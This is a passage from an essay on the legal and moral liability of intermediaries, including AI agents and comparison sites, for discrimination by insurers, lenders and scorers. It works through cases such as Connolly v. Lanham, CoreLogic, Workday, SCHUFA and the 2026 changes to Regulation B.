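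George Sher rejected that conclusion in *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his examples, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets into an argument with the staff that lasts for hours, and forgets the dog. She never chose to neglect it, but Sher holds her responsible because she fell short of a standard that applied to her, and the lapse came from her own psychology. His account suits companies better than Rosen's does. A firm can divide the work so that no employee ever faces the question, and it would be odd if that arrangement excused the firm. Rosen's regress may also be short here, because anyone who ran an insurance comparison service in 2026 had years of published audits to learn from and would struggle to show that the question had never come up.

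A manager might know about the gap but think it is fair because postcode predicts claims. Elizabeth Harman argued in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) that holding a false moral view generally doesn't excuse acting on it. Rosen would excuse a manager who had thought carefully about whether the gap was fair. American regulators still disagree about proxies, so a manager who has studied the question and sides with the actuaries has a better excuse than one who knows that A puts ethnicity into its formula and sees nothing wrong with that.

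In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilfully ignorant people can be treated as if they knew a fact if they believe it highly probable that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The case involved a Hong Kong company that had copied a French firm's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it was a copy. A manager who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that A discriminates, and refuses a test because it costs too much, meets neither condition, although the refusal may still be careless.

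A site's motive for deleting users' data after a month can be hard to judge, because deletion protects privacy but also removes the data needed to find a gap. Privacy is the likely reason if the site has always done this, but if it starts the week after a complaint about A, a suspicious reader would conclude that the site wants to keep a gap from being found.

### When the agent has to look

Nobody can investigate everything, so a duty to inquire needs some threshold. A famous one comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. For an agent deciding whether to test an insurer, the comparison would be

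cost of testing < p × d × f × L

where p is the probability that the insurer discriminates, d the chance that the test would detect it, f the chance that a finding would put the overcharge right, and L the total overcharge.

In an invented example, p is 5 per cent, d is 50 per cent and f is 25 per cent. If 1,000 of a site's users each pay A 120 too much, L is 120,000 and the right-hand side is 750, so a test that costs 500 is worth running. For an agent with one such user, the right-hand side is 0.75, so hardly any test would be worth running. If a credible complaint raises p to 30 per cent, the site's figure rises from 750 to 4,500.

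The factor f matters because A is still the cheapest insurer for the user in the opening example. Learning about the 780 saves that user money only if someone can act on the information, for example by getting A to change its price or a regulator to intervene.

As a moral rule, the formula is flawed because it gives less protection to smaller groups. If only 20 of the site's users belong to the group that A overcharges, the figure falls to 15 and the site may ignore them, though each loses as much as before. People who think discrimination wrongs each person it affects will want a minimum level of checking however small the group is. The formula still helps explain why a large comparison site has to check more carefully than a single user's assistant, and why a complaint changes what both ought to do.

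### The American credit rule, clause by clause

American law already has a standard of this kind for loans. It is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules, publishes the text as *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a car loan, and the assistant picks three lenders and sends them the user's details.

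A "creditor" in the full sense is someone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including by setting the terms. The term also covers a buyer of loans who takes part in the decision. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the example of an investor who influences a lender by indicating whether it will buy the loan. The assistant does none of these things.

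The next clause widens the definition of "creditor", but only for the general ban on discrimination and the ban on statements that discourage people from applying. Under those two bans, a creditor is also someone who "regularly refers applicants or prospective applicants to creditors", or who selects or offers to select creditors for them. The CFPB's examples are estate agents, car dealers, home builders and home-improvement contractors. An assistant that picks three lenders for a user seems to fit this clause, and because it covers "prospective" applicants, it applies even if the user is only shopping around.

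The creditor would be the company behind the assistant, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. The word "regularly" probably excludes a hobbyist who writes a script to find one loan. It is less clear whether the rule covers an assistant that only fills in the form for a lender the user has named. It may not apply at all, because the assistant is hardly selecting a lender and its work is difficult to describe as a referral.

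Then comes the excuse. A person is not a creditor with regard to another creditor's violation unless they "knew or had reasonable notice of the act, policy, or practice" behind it. Several details matter here:

- The excuse covers only violations by another creditor. If the assistant itself sends Black users to dearer lenders, its operator can't plead ignorance of what the lenders were doing.
- The operator needs notice of the practice, not of its illegality. One that knows a lender adds half a point for customers with foreign names gains nothing by saying it thought this was legal.
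- There has to be a violation to know about. With the end of disparate impact under Regulation B in 2026, a neutral rule that merely burdens one group more no longer counts, whereas a deliberate proxy still can.
- The notice must arrive "before becoming involved in the credit transaction".

The last condition is lenient only on the first occasion. An operator that learns of the practice after sending an application on Monday is excused for that application, but not for one it sends to the same lender for someone else on Tuesday. A company that handles thousands of applications a day can therefore use the excuse only briefly after each discovery.

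The clause exists in two versions. The Federal Reserve's version, which now applies mainly to certain car dealers, still had the full wording on 17 July 2026. The CFPB's version, which covers most other lenders, had the same wording in 2024. The CFPB's November 2025 proposal, which preceded the 2026 amendments, concerned disparate impact, discouraging statements and special lending programmes. It did not change the definition of a creditor, so the clause very probably remains in the CFPB's version too.

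Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex, which gives them a legitimate reason for not knowing these things. A firm that only refers applicants counts as a creditor just for the regulation's two general rules, so the ban as worded doesn't apply to it, and it would find it harder to argue that the law kept it from knowing. Regulation B doesn't govern car insurance, so for A's quote it is only a model of how a standard of notice can work.

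### Connolly v. Lanham

The best-known test of what a company should have known about someone else's bias comes from home appraisals. An appraiser estimates a house's value, and a lender uses that estimate to decide how much to lend. The appraiser corresponds to the scorer, and the lender to the decision-maker.

Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, two Black professors in Baltimore, bought their house for $450,000 in 2017 and applied to the lender loanDepot in 2021 to refinance it. According to their complaint, loanDepot approved a loan at 2.25 per cent on condition that an appraisal supported a value of $550,000. The appraiser, Shane Lanham, met the family and valued the house at $472,000, so loanDepot refused the loan. The couple told the loan officer that they thought race had affected the figure. He invited them to send a letter within ten days, but didn't answer it and stopped returning their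 calls. When they reached him months later, he told them that the sixty days for an appeal had passed, though they hadn't known they could appeal.

Seven months after the first appraisal, they tried another lender. This time they took down family photographs, and a white colleague posed as the homeowner. The second appraiser valued the house at $750,000.

The couple sued Lanham and loanDepot in 2022. loanDepot argued, among other things, that appraiser-independence rules stopped it from correcting or disregarding Lanham's figure. The Department of Justice (2023), joined by the CFPB, called this "patently false" in *United States’ Motion for Leave to File Statement of Interest*. The department argued that a lender is liable if it relies on an appraisal it knows or should know is discriminatory, but took no position on whether loanDepot had done so. The Mortgage Bankers Association took the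 opposite view of the law that April, according to a headline in Law360's *Connolly et al v. Lanham et al*.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), let most of the case go ahead. It relied partly on a federal housing regulation that makes a person directly liable for failing to act promptly against another party's discrimination if the person knew or should have known about it and had the power to correct it. The extent of that power depends on the person's control over the other party and any other legal responsibility the person has for the other party's conduct.

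loanDepot settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum and a promise to change its policies, as The Real Deal's *Redlining Expert Settles Appraisal Bias Suit With Lender* (2024) reported. Mott had died of cancer a few weeks earlier. The claims against Lanham continued, and on 17 July 2025 Judge Stephanie Gallagher granted him summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial.

According to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Insights* (2025), the judge found that the couple had made an initial case of discrimination but hadn't shown that Lanham's explanation, which pointed to the busy road, the choice of comparable houses and normal professional method, was a pretext. Their expert was a sociologist who had never carried out an appraisal. American Banker's *Appraisal bias suit that sparked policy changes is dismissed* quotes a passage in which the judge accepted that discrimination could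 be the real motive even for a valuation within the reasonable range, but saw no evidence of it here. She also dismissed Lanham's claim that the couple had defamed him. Connolly had until mid-August 2025 to appeal. Peck wrote in *Appraiser Vindicated* that the case had "finally come to an end".

loanDepot paid to settle a claim that it had relied on a discriminatory appraisal, and the court later found too little evidence that the appraisal was discriminatory. This looks unfair to the lender if "should have known" means that it should have concluded Lanham was biased, but more reasonable if it means that a lender who receives a specific complaint should investigate it. The 2023 opinion dwells on the unanswered letter, the missed appeal and loanDepot's failure to order a second appraisal, all of which would have been poor conduct even if Lanham's figure was right. An agent that hears a serious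 complaint about A likewise has to take it into account in what it does next, even if it hasn't concluded that A discriminates.

### The Denver duplex

Francesca Cheroutes, who is Black, owns a duplex in Denver. An appraisal for her existing Rocket Mortgage loan had valued it at $860,000 in May 2020. When she applied to Rocket for a cheaper loan the following January, the company hired Solidifi, a firm that manages appraisals, and Solidifi used an appraiser called Maksym Mykhailyna. He valued the duplex at $640,000, about 26 per cent less, although prices had risen over those eight months.

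The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set out the allegations in its *Order* (2025) and had to assume at that stage that they were true. Mykhailyna's contract required him to use comparable sales within a mile, but all but one he chose were farther away. He used only duplexes in areas with many more Black residents and passed over more expensive ones nearby. He also named the wrong primary school.

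Cheroutes told five Rocket employees that she thought the appraisal was discriminatory and explained why. The loan officer agreed that the drop in value made no sense. Other employees passed her from one department to the next and promised a review, but Rocket neither investigated nor told Solidifi about her complaint, although it did ask for the correction of an unrelated error. One employee told her he could no longer help because she had raised discrimination. Rocket then cancelled her application, citing the low valuation.

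The Justice Department sued Rocket in October 2024. Rocket called the suit "baseless", and its president complained that the government was blaming it for an independent appraiser who worked through an unaffiliated firm. In court, Rocket argued that the law prohibited it from correcting the appraisal. The appraiser independence rules exist because lenders once pressured appraisers to inflate values so that loans would go through.

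In September 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case. The same federal rules expressly let a lender ask an appraiser to consider more information, explain the valuation or correct errors. They also let the lender obtain several valuations and choose the most reliable. Rocket never explained why it hadn't ordered a second appraisal, although the government had raised the point.

Even if an agent can't change A's formula, it could ask A to check the details it used, forward the user's complaint or get another quote. Rocket likewise couldn't dictate the value of the duplex, and didn't need to.

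Solidifi is the closest of the three companies to an agent that relays a quote, because it reviewed the appraisal and sent it to Rocket the same day. The court held that Solidifi could be liable for Mykhailyna's discrimination even if it neither knew nor should have known about it. The housing regulation makes a company liable in this way for people who act on its behalf and under its control, even if they aren't employees. Solidifi had put Mykhailyna on its panel, trained him, monitored him, made him use its software and reserved the right to demand changes.

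An ordinary comparison site has no such control over A. It doesn't train A's actuaries or own their work. But a company that commissions its own affordability score from a contractor, and uses it to decide which lenders to show, is much closer to Solidifi's position. It shouldn't expect to be protected because it doesn't know how the score works.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In a separate suit, Rocket complained that the housing department held lenders responsible for appraisers while telling lenders to keep their distance from them. A judge dismissed that suit in March 2026 because the department had since withdrawn the policies at issue. Baynes (2026), in *Rocket and DOJ may be poised to settle appraisal bias suit*, reported that both sides told the Colorado court in early August that they saw "a reasonable prospect of settlement for all or part of this case".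 Martinez (2026), in *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case*, added that neither side suggested a deal was imminent. Colorado revoked Mykhailyna's licence in 2025 for having unlicensed people abroad complete appraisals, not for discrimination.

### Knowing help under British law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 sets a less demanding standard for agents. Section 112 forbids knowingly helping another person do something that the Act prohibits, such as discriminating when providing a service to the public. An agent who should have known about the discrimination but was merely careless is not liable under that section. An agent who deliberately ignored the obvious may be, because English courts often treat such people as if they knew.

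Two House of Lords decisions from 2001, on an earlier law with similar wording, show what counts as help. In *Anyanwu v South Bank Student Union*, the judges held that help need only be more than negligible. In *Hallam v Avery*, police officers warned a council that Gypsies might attend a wedding reception in its hall, and the council then imposed discriminatory conditions. The judges held that the officers hadn't helped the council to discriminate, because they only gave it information and the council made its own decision. An agent that sends A a user's postcode could try the same argument. That argument is weaker for a site that also brings A the customer and takes a commission.

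The Act also gives the helper a defence if it reasonably relied on the other party's statement that its conduct was lawful. An insurer that knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement of this kind commits an offence. A comparison site could therefore ask each insurer on its panel for a written assurance, which would take very little effort.

The assurance would have to come from the insurer and address the right question. The British trade body's statement that its members never use ethnicity does neither. Even a good assurance stops being reasonable to rely on once the site has strong evidence against it. The site might also file the letter and never think about the subject again, in which case the defence would have made it less careful.

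### Three agents

The table applies these standards to three agents and assumes that all three arrange the kind of transaction each law covers. The verdicts are inferences from the laws' wording and the cases.

| What the agent has | US credit rule | US housing rule | UK Equality Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market-wide study | Probably no notice about any one lender | Probably not enough | No knowledge |
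| A user's detailed complaint | Notice, for later applications | Notice, and a duty to use any power to correct | Knowledge only if it accepts the complaint |
| A gap in its own logs | Notice once staff have seen it, perhaps earlier | The same, if it has power to correct | Knowledge once staff understand the cause |

An agent that has read a market-wide study, such as the Italian audit, still can't tell whether A is one of the insurers that discriminate. The test in Regulation B is whether the agent had notice of the particular practice behind a violation, and a general suspicion of the whole market doesn't meet it. But an agent that has read the audit can no longer say that the question never occurred to it. If it is large enough to test its panel cheaply and decides not to, its later ignorance is harder to excuse, though it may not be legally liable.

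How the second agent should respond depends on what the user tells it. "This price is racist" adds little to what the agent already knew, but "My neighbour has the same car, age and record, and A charges her 780" gives the agent something to check and is close to the evidence Cheroutes gave Rocket. Under the credit rule, the complaint comes too late to make the agent liable for this user's application, but it counts for the next one. The housing rule is better for the user who complained, because it faults the agent for failing to act after hearing the complaint.

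An AI assistant can easily repeat Rocket's failure with the five employees. If users complain about A in five separate conversations, the assistant may answer each politely and keep no record connecting them. The law generally treats what a firm's employees learn in handling a matter as known to the firm, and it would be strange if that stopped being true when software replaced the employees. An operator that lets its assistant receive complaints should give it a way to pass them on.

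The third agent's position changes as people examine the data. Unexamined logs contain evidence of the gap, but it would be a stretch to say the company knows about it. Once an analyst has seen that A's quotes run higher for one group with similar records, the company has reasonable notice, even if traffic might explain the difference. If the analyst's manager then orders the team to stop before it can check for traffic, the company is close to the deep-fryer case. Under a rule that required actual knowledge, the manager would benefit from giving that order. A "should have known" standard removes much of the benefit, but only if a court or regulator is willing to ask what the company could have learned from records it already had.

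## Who is liable when several parties stand between a score and an outcome

An agent that knows a quote is biased may still not be liable for it, because a court will also ask whether the agent caused the harm. When one company computes a score, another makes the decision and a third passes the result to the user, each can blame another. Judges and regulators have settled such disputes in different ways.

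### CoreLogic and the landlord's settings

The most detailed American ruling is *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

Carmen Arroyo lived in a one-bedroom apartment in Windham, Connecticut. After an accident in 2015 left her son Mikhail with a brain injury, she asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment so that he could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked his record in April 2016 with CrimSAFE, a screening product sold by CoreLogic. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential rejected him.

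The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Arroyo didn't learn this until December, and Winn didn't let Mikhail move in until the following June, after Pennsylvania had dropped the charge. Winn told the state's human rights commission that it didn't know the facts behind the criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Winn's rejection letter, which never reached the Arroyos, had said that CoreLogic did not make the decision.

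Arroyo settled with Winn and sued CoreLogic. She argued that rejecting tenants over criminal records violates the Fair Housing Act because it has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. After a ten-day trial, a district judge ruled that the act didn't apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord decided who got an apartment.

The Second Circuit reached the same result on different grounds. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. The judges reasoned that because those words concern results, the act excludes no class of defendant. They listed earlier cases in which courts had considered claims against banks, a municipality, estate agents and home insurers. A go-between therefore can't defeat a claim simply by showing that it isn't the landlord.

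But Arroyo still had to prove that CoreLogic caused the rejection before the question of whether the practice was justified could arise, and her case ended at the causation step.

The court took its test of causation from *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017). Miami had sued banks over discriminatory mortgages that, it said, led to foreclosures and lost tax revenue. The Supreme Court held that there must be a direct relation between the conduct and the harm, and that foreseeability alone isn't enough. Liability generally doesn't go "beyond the first step" in the causal chain.

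The judges found that Winn made a series of decisions between CrimSAFE's report and Mikhail's rejection. Winn chose which offences mattered and how far back to look, up to a maximum of 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It also chose who could see the full record, what message came with the report and whether to investigate further. CrimSAFE found the shoplifting charge only because Winn had set it to look for such charges. Winn had kept the default message, which told staff to verify that the records applied to the applicant and follow their own screening policies.

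Arroyo's lawyers had argued in NHLP's *Arroyo Opening Brief* (2023), prepared with the National Housing Law Project, that a landlord's power to override a bad report doesn't break the chain of causation. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, from the Biden years, supported her side. The court rejected several versions of the argument:

- CoreLogic could have removed charges that never led to a conviction from its database. The judges answered that federal law lets it report them for seven years, and that supplying legal information doesn't breach the housing act.
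- The staff who dealt with Arroyo couldn't see the record itself. But CrimSAFE showed everything by default. Winn had switched this off because it feared that staff who earned leasing commissions would decide in their own interest.
- Courts sometimes blame a biased subordinate whose false report leads an unwitting boss to fire someone, a doctrine known as the "cat's paw". The judges held that it applies only when the decision-maker is a mere conduit, and Winn was applying its own policies.

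The last answer is the least convincing on these facts. The leasing agent saw only "Record(s) Found", ignored the instruction to verify it and told Arroyo that Winn had turned Mikhail down. Nobody had yet made a judgement about him. Winn had exercised its discretion earlier, when it chose the settings. That makes Winn the main wrongdoer, if there was a wrong, but it doesn't show that CoreLogic's report contributed little.

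The court also threw out the claim of the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit that had sued alongside Arroyo. An organisation can't give itself the right to sue by spending money to oppose what a company does. The ruling will make disparities harder to challenge, since such organisations can often collect evidence about many applicants more easily than a single rejected tenant can.

### The first-step test applied to quotes

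The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover car insurance, so suppose the user wants a mortgage or home insurance instead. An agent that only relays A's quote would very probably not be liable under the CoreLogic test. It sends A the user's details, much as CoreLogic sent records to Winn, but A then applies its own formula and the user decides whether to accept the price. The agent is arguably in a better position than CoreLogic was, because CoreLogic gave the landlord a reason to reject Mikhail, whereas the agent gives the user information about A.

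An agent that decides which quotes appear is in a weaker position. If it omits an insurer, nobody further along the chain can correct the omission, because the user can't choose a policy they never see. The closest precedent is the case of an estate agent who shows Black buyers homes only in certain neighbourhoods. The Second Circuit has long accepted that the estate agent can be liable, even though the buyer could have gone to another one.

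The omission still has to be discriminatory. Dropping B for every user because B's website is slow would be legal, even if it leaves some users with A's surcharge. A comparison site that used postcodes to decide who sees B would be applying its own selection rule, and a court could ask whether that rule burdens one ethnic group without justification.

Liability also depends heavily on who chooses the settings. A user who asks an assistant to compare A, B and C by annual price is doing roughly what Winn did. But most users will accept the defaults, which the company behind the assistant chooses. CoreLogic's defaults helped its defence because they gave landlords more information and instructions to check it. A company whose assistant shows only the cheapest quote and buys it unless the user objects would find it much harder to blame the user.

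The ruling gives companies a good reason to leave decisions to their customers, but a company could easily appear to do so by adding a message like "please review all offers carefully," even if its own data shows that hardly anyone does. The Second Circuit relied on controls that Winn had actually used, so a disclaimer alone shouldn't be enough.

### Workday and software that rejects people

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring software and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026), his complaint was that the software blocked him before employers could consider him.

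American employment laws cover employers and their agents. In law, an agent acts on another's behalf, and here Workday would be acting for the employers, not the job applicant. Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Mobley could sue on this basis. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding whom to reject, and that its software did more than apply criteria they had set. Lin contrasted the software with a spreadsheet or an email program, whose maker has no such role. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

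In May 2025 she let Mobley's age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In a later dispute, the judge found it "odd" for a Californian company to argue that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply to it (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). Sellers (2026) reported in June that she had again refused to dismiss the claims (*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

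Workday and CoreLogic are easier to reconcile than they look because the CoreLogic judges had a full trial record showing that the landlord set the criteria, while Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. If a trial shows that employers wrote the rules and Workday's software merely applied them, the case will look much more like CoreLogic.

A company that fetches quotes for users could be in Workday's position if it also screens those users for lenders or insurers. Suppose a lender pays a comparison site to forward only promising applicants, and the site's own model decides who is promising. The site is then doing part of the lender's job, even if it tells users it works for them. This is especially likely in insurance, because many human insurance agents legally represent insurers.

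### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank refused her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it described its methods only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when the recipient of the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

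In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in the loan applicant's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to give her one. In the United States, the property manager WinnResidential and the tenant-screening company CoreLogic left Carmen Arroyo in a similar position for months.

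Where the ruling applies, the scorer needs a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent, and generally has to let people contest the result and have a human look at it. It doesn't have to pay damages for discrimination just because the score counts as a decision. The European judges looked at what banks did with the score, whereas the Second Circuit gave great weight to what the landlord was free to do. On the European approach, it would have mattered that the leasing agent followed the CrimSAFE report without question. CoreLogic could still have distinguished itself from SCHUFA, which devised its own score, because CrimSAFE searched for the kinds of records Winn had chosen.

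The reasoning in SCHUFA doesn't extend to an agent that relays a score, because the agent didn't produce it. It could extend to a comparison site that rates how affordable a loan is for each user and passes the rating to lenders that nearly always follow it. The argument is harder if only the user sees the rating, because the user is then making a choice about their own money.

### Lenders that paid for their go-betweens' discretion

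Sometimes the score is neutral and the go-between introduces the bias. When Americans finance a car at a dealership, the dealer often sends their details to an outside lender, which replies with an interest rate based on credit risk, called the buy rate. Lenders have commonly let dealers add up to about two percentage points to that rate and keep much of the extra interest. If a lender quotes 5 per cent for two customers, the dealer might offer one 5.5 and the other 7.

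In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally, a large car lender, of letting dealers charge minority borrowers higher mark-ups than white borrowers with similar credit. Black borrowers paid about 0.29 percentage points more than white borrowers, or a few hundred dollars over a typical loan. Ally paid $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers. Honda's finance company paid $24 million in 2015 and agreed to lower its limit on mark-ups. The agencies objected to the policy of giving dealers discretion over mark-ups and rewarding them for using it, so a lender could face a claim even if it hadn't set a discriminatory rate itself.

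The government had to estimate borrowers' ethnicity from surnames and addresses, and lenders complained that this exaggerated the gaps. If dealers with more Black customers charge everyone more, a disparity can also appear across a lender's whole business even when every dealer treats its own customers alike. But in that case only the lender can see the disparity, which is a reason to hold it responsible. In 2018 Congress revoked the CFPB's guidance on dealer mark-ups.

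Mortgage lenders faced discrimination claims after the financial crisis. Countrywide agreed in 2011 to pay $335 million over loans made by its own staff and by independent brokers. The following year Wells Fargo agreed to pay $175 million, mostly for borrowers who had come through brokers. The Justice Department alleged that in the Chicago area in 2007, a Black borrower taking out a $300,000 loan through a broker paid on average $2,937 more in fees than a similar white borrower. Wells Fargo denied wrongdoing. Since 2011, federal rules have banned paying mortgage brokers more for arranging loans with higher rates.

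These were settlements, so no court tested the theory. They still show that responsibility can extend from the company that deals with the customer to the company that sets its incentives.

| Case | Who had discretion over the outcome | Who had to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| CoreLogic | The landlord, mainly through its settings | The landlord, which settled |
| Workday | Allegedly the vendor's software | The vendor, if the claim succeeds |
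| SCHUFA | The banks, which almost always followed the score | The scorer, under data protection law |
| Ally and Wells Fargo | Dealers and brokers | The lenders that gave them discretion |

An insurer that lets comparison sites choose their own rankings and pays them higher commissions on more expensive policies gives them an incentive much like the dealers'. If one ethnic group ends up with more expensive policies as a result, the settlements suggest examining the insurer's commission plan as well as the sites' rankings. It may no longer be possible to bring such a case, however.

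### The credit rule since July 2026

*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the CFPB's amendments to the regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for almost fifty years, but under the amended version the act does not allow them. Neutral criteria remain illegal if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

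A lender no longer breaches the rule if its model produces higher prices in postcode P because of who lives there and nobody intended this. It is less clear whether the lender breaches the rule if it finds out and keeps using the model. Prince and Schwarcz would call that intentional. But in constitutional cases the Supreme Court has required that the decision-maker acted because of the harm to a group, not merely despite knowing about it. A court that applied this test to lending would let the lender keep using the model for profit.

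The CFPB's final rule rests mainly on the wording of the act, which makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other traits. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court found disparate impact liability in the Fair Housing Act partly because "otherwise make unavailable" refers to the consequences of an action. Employment law has a similar phrase about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, but the credit act does not. The CFPB adds that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied on congressional committee reports and never analysed the act's wording.

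The other side also has legal arguments. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact. A Senate report on the 1976 credit law cited *Griggs* as a guide, and Congress failed to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have required proof of intent. Other opponents, whose comments the CFPB summarises, noted that the act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they award punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional.

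The CFPB's best reply is that purpose and committee reports can't supply words that Congress left out. Its position is weakest on another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. That section bans discrimination "because of" race and has no phrase about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it too allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this and relied on an older case about a badly drafted education law. That may persuade the present Court to read the precedent narrowly, but it doesn't show that the text settles the matter. The failed bills prove little, since Congress rejects bills for many reasons.

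A borrower can still sue and argue that the act covers disparate impact, because the CFPB's reading doesn't bind the courts. Since 2024, courts have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. But the act protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so the borrower would probably win nothing for conduct after July.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington in May. Two of its plaintiffs are companies that help lenders test for discrimination, and they say they are already losing work. Lost work is an ordinary business loss, which should give them a firmer right to sue than the Connecticut non-profit had. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration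 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The plaintiffs also object that the CFPB narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, which covers agents that regularly refer people to lenders. The ban now applies only to words and images that the creditor knows, or has reason to know, would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. A site that silently leaves good lenders off some people's lists wouldn't be discouraging anyone in this sense, though doing so by race could still be disparate treatment. A truthful warning about another lender's prices also seems to fall outside the ban, because the definition concerns what the speaker would do with an application.

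The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B covers many car dealers, and it still recognised disparate impact when the CFPB changed its own version. Unless the Federal Reserve makes the same change, a dealer could be subject to a stricter regulation than the lender whose rate it marks up.

### The FTC, housing law and the states

The FTC enforces the credit act against many companies that aren't banks, and it can also act against unfair or deceptive practices generally. In a 2022 case against Passport, a group of car dealers near Washington, the FTC argued that charging Black and Latino customers more was unfair in itself. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman in 2025, had opposed that use of the law as a commissioner. In April 2025 the president ordered the FTC and other agencies to review their pending disparate impact cases, aiming to abandon the theory wherever possible.

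The FTC's power over deception doesn't depend on that dispute. If a comparison site promises to search the whole market but leaves out insurers that don't pay it, the FTC could act without proving any disparity between groups. This power protects users from misleading agents, but it doesn't apply to an agent that reports A's price accurately.

Housing law is the main federal exception. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still stands, and the Second Circuit applied its framework in CoreLogic. Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reports that in January the justices declined to review a mortgage case that raised disparate impact. The denial left existing law in place without endorsing the result. A mortgage lender therefore still has to worry about unintended disparities that a car lender may now be able to ignore.

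States can go further. In 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using default rates at their colleges. New Jersey has adopted a disparate impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reported the lenders' objection that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. The CFPB shares this worry. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the CFPB found no example of this in fifty years, and that removing a needless barrier helps every borrower who faces it.

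Insurance has separate rules because a 1945 federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, leaves its regulation largely to the states. An 1866 civil rights law still bans deliberate racial discrimination in all contracts, including car insurance. Beyond that, a driver's protection depends on where they live. Most states let car insurers use credit history, but California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't. New York expects insurers to assess outside data for unfair discrimination.

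Colorado has gone furthest, with a 2021 law that restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data and models built on it. Their use is unfair if the data or model correlates with race, sex or another listed trait and produces a disproportionately bad outcome for people with that trait, and if that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses. The law doesn't require proof of intent. The state first required life insurers to set up systems for governing such data and models, then extended this to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must also oversee the vendors that supply the data and models, so they can't answer a regulator as Winn did, by saying they trusted the report.

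Colorado's definition is hard to apply to the two-postcode example because its wording allows two readings. The insurer that charges 560 in P and 440 in Q will say that its prices match losses exactly, so nothing exceeds a reasonable correlation. A regulator could answer that postcode itself has no effect on losses in the example, and that a correlation that exists only because of who lives in each postcode isn't reasonable.

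| Product | Deliberate racial discrimination | Neutral rule with an unjustified disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Illegal | Illegal under federal housing law |
| Car loan | Illegal | Legal on the CFPB's reading, illegal in some states |
| Home insurance | Illegal | Several courts apply housing law, and states differ |
| Car insurance | Illegal | Mostly a matter of state law, strictest in Colorado |

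An agent that serves the whole country could therefore relay a price gap legally in one state, then relay the same kind of gap in another state where the insurer broke the law by setting it.

### Whether a narrower law narrows the moral duty

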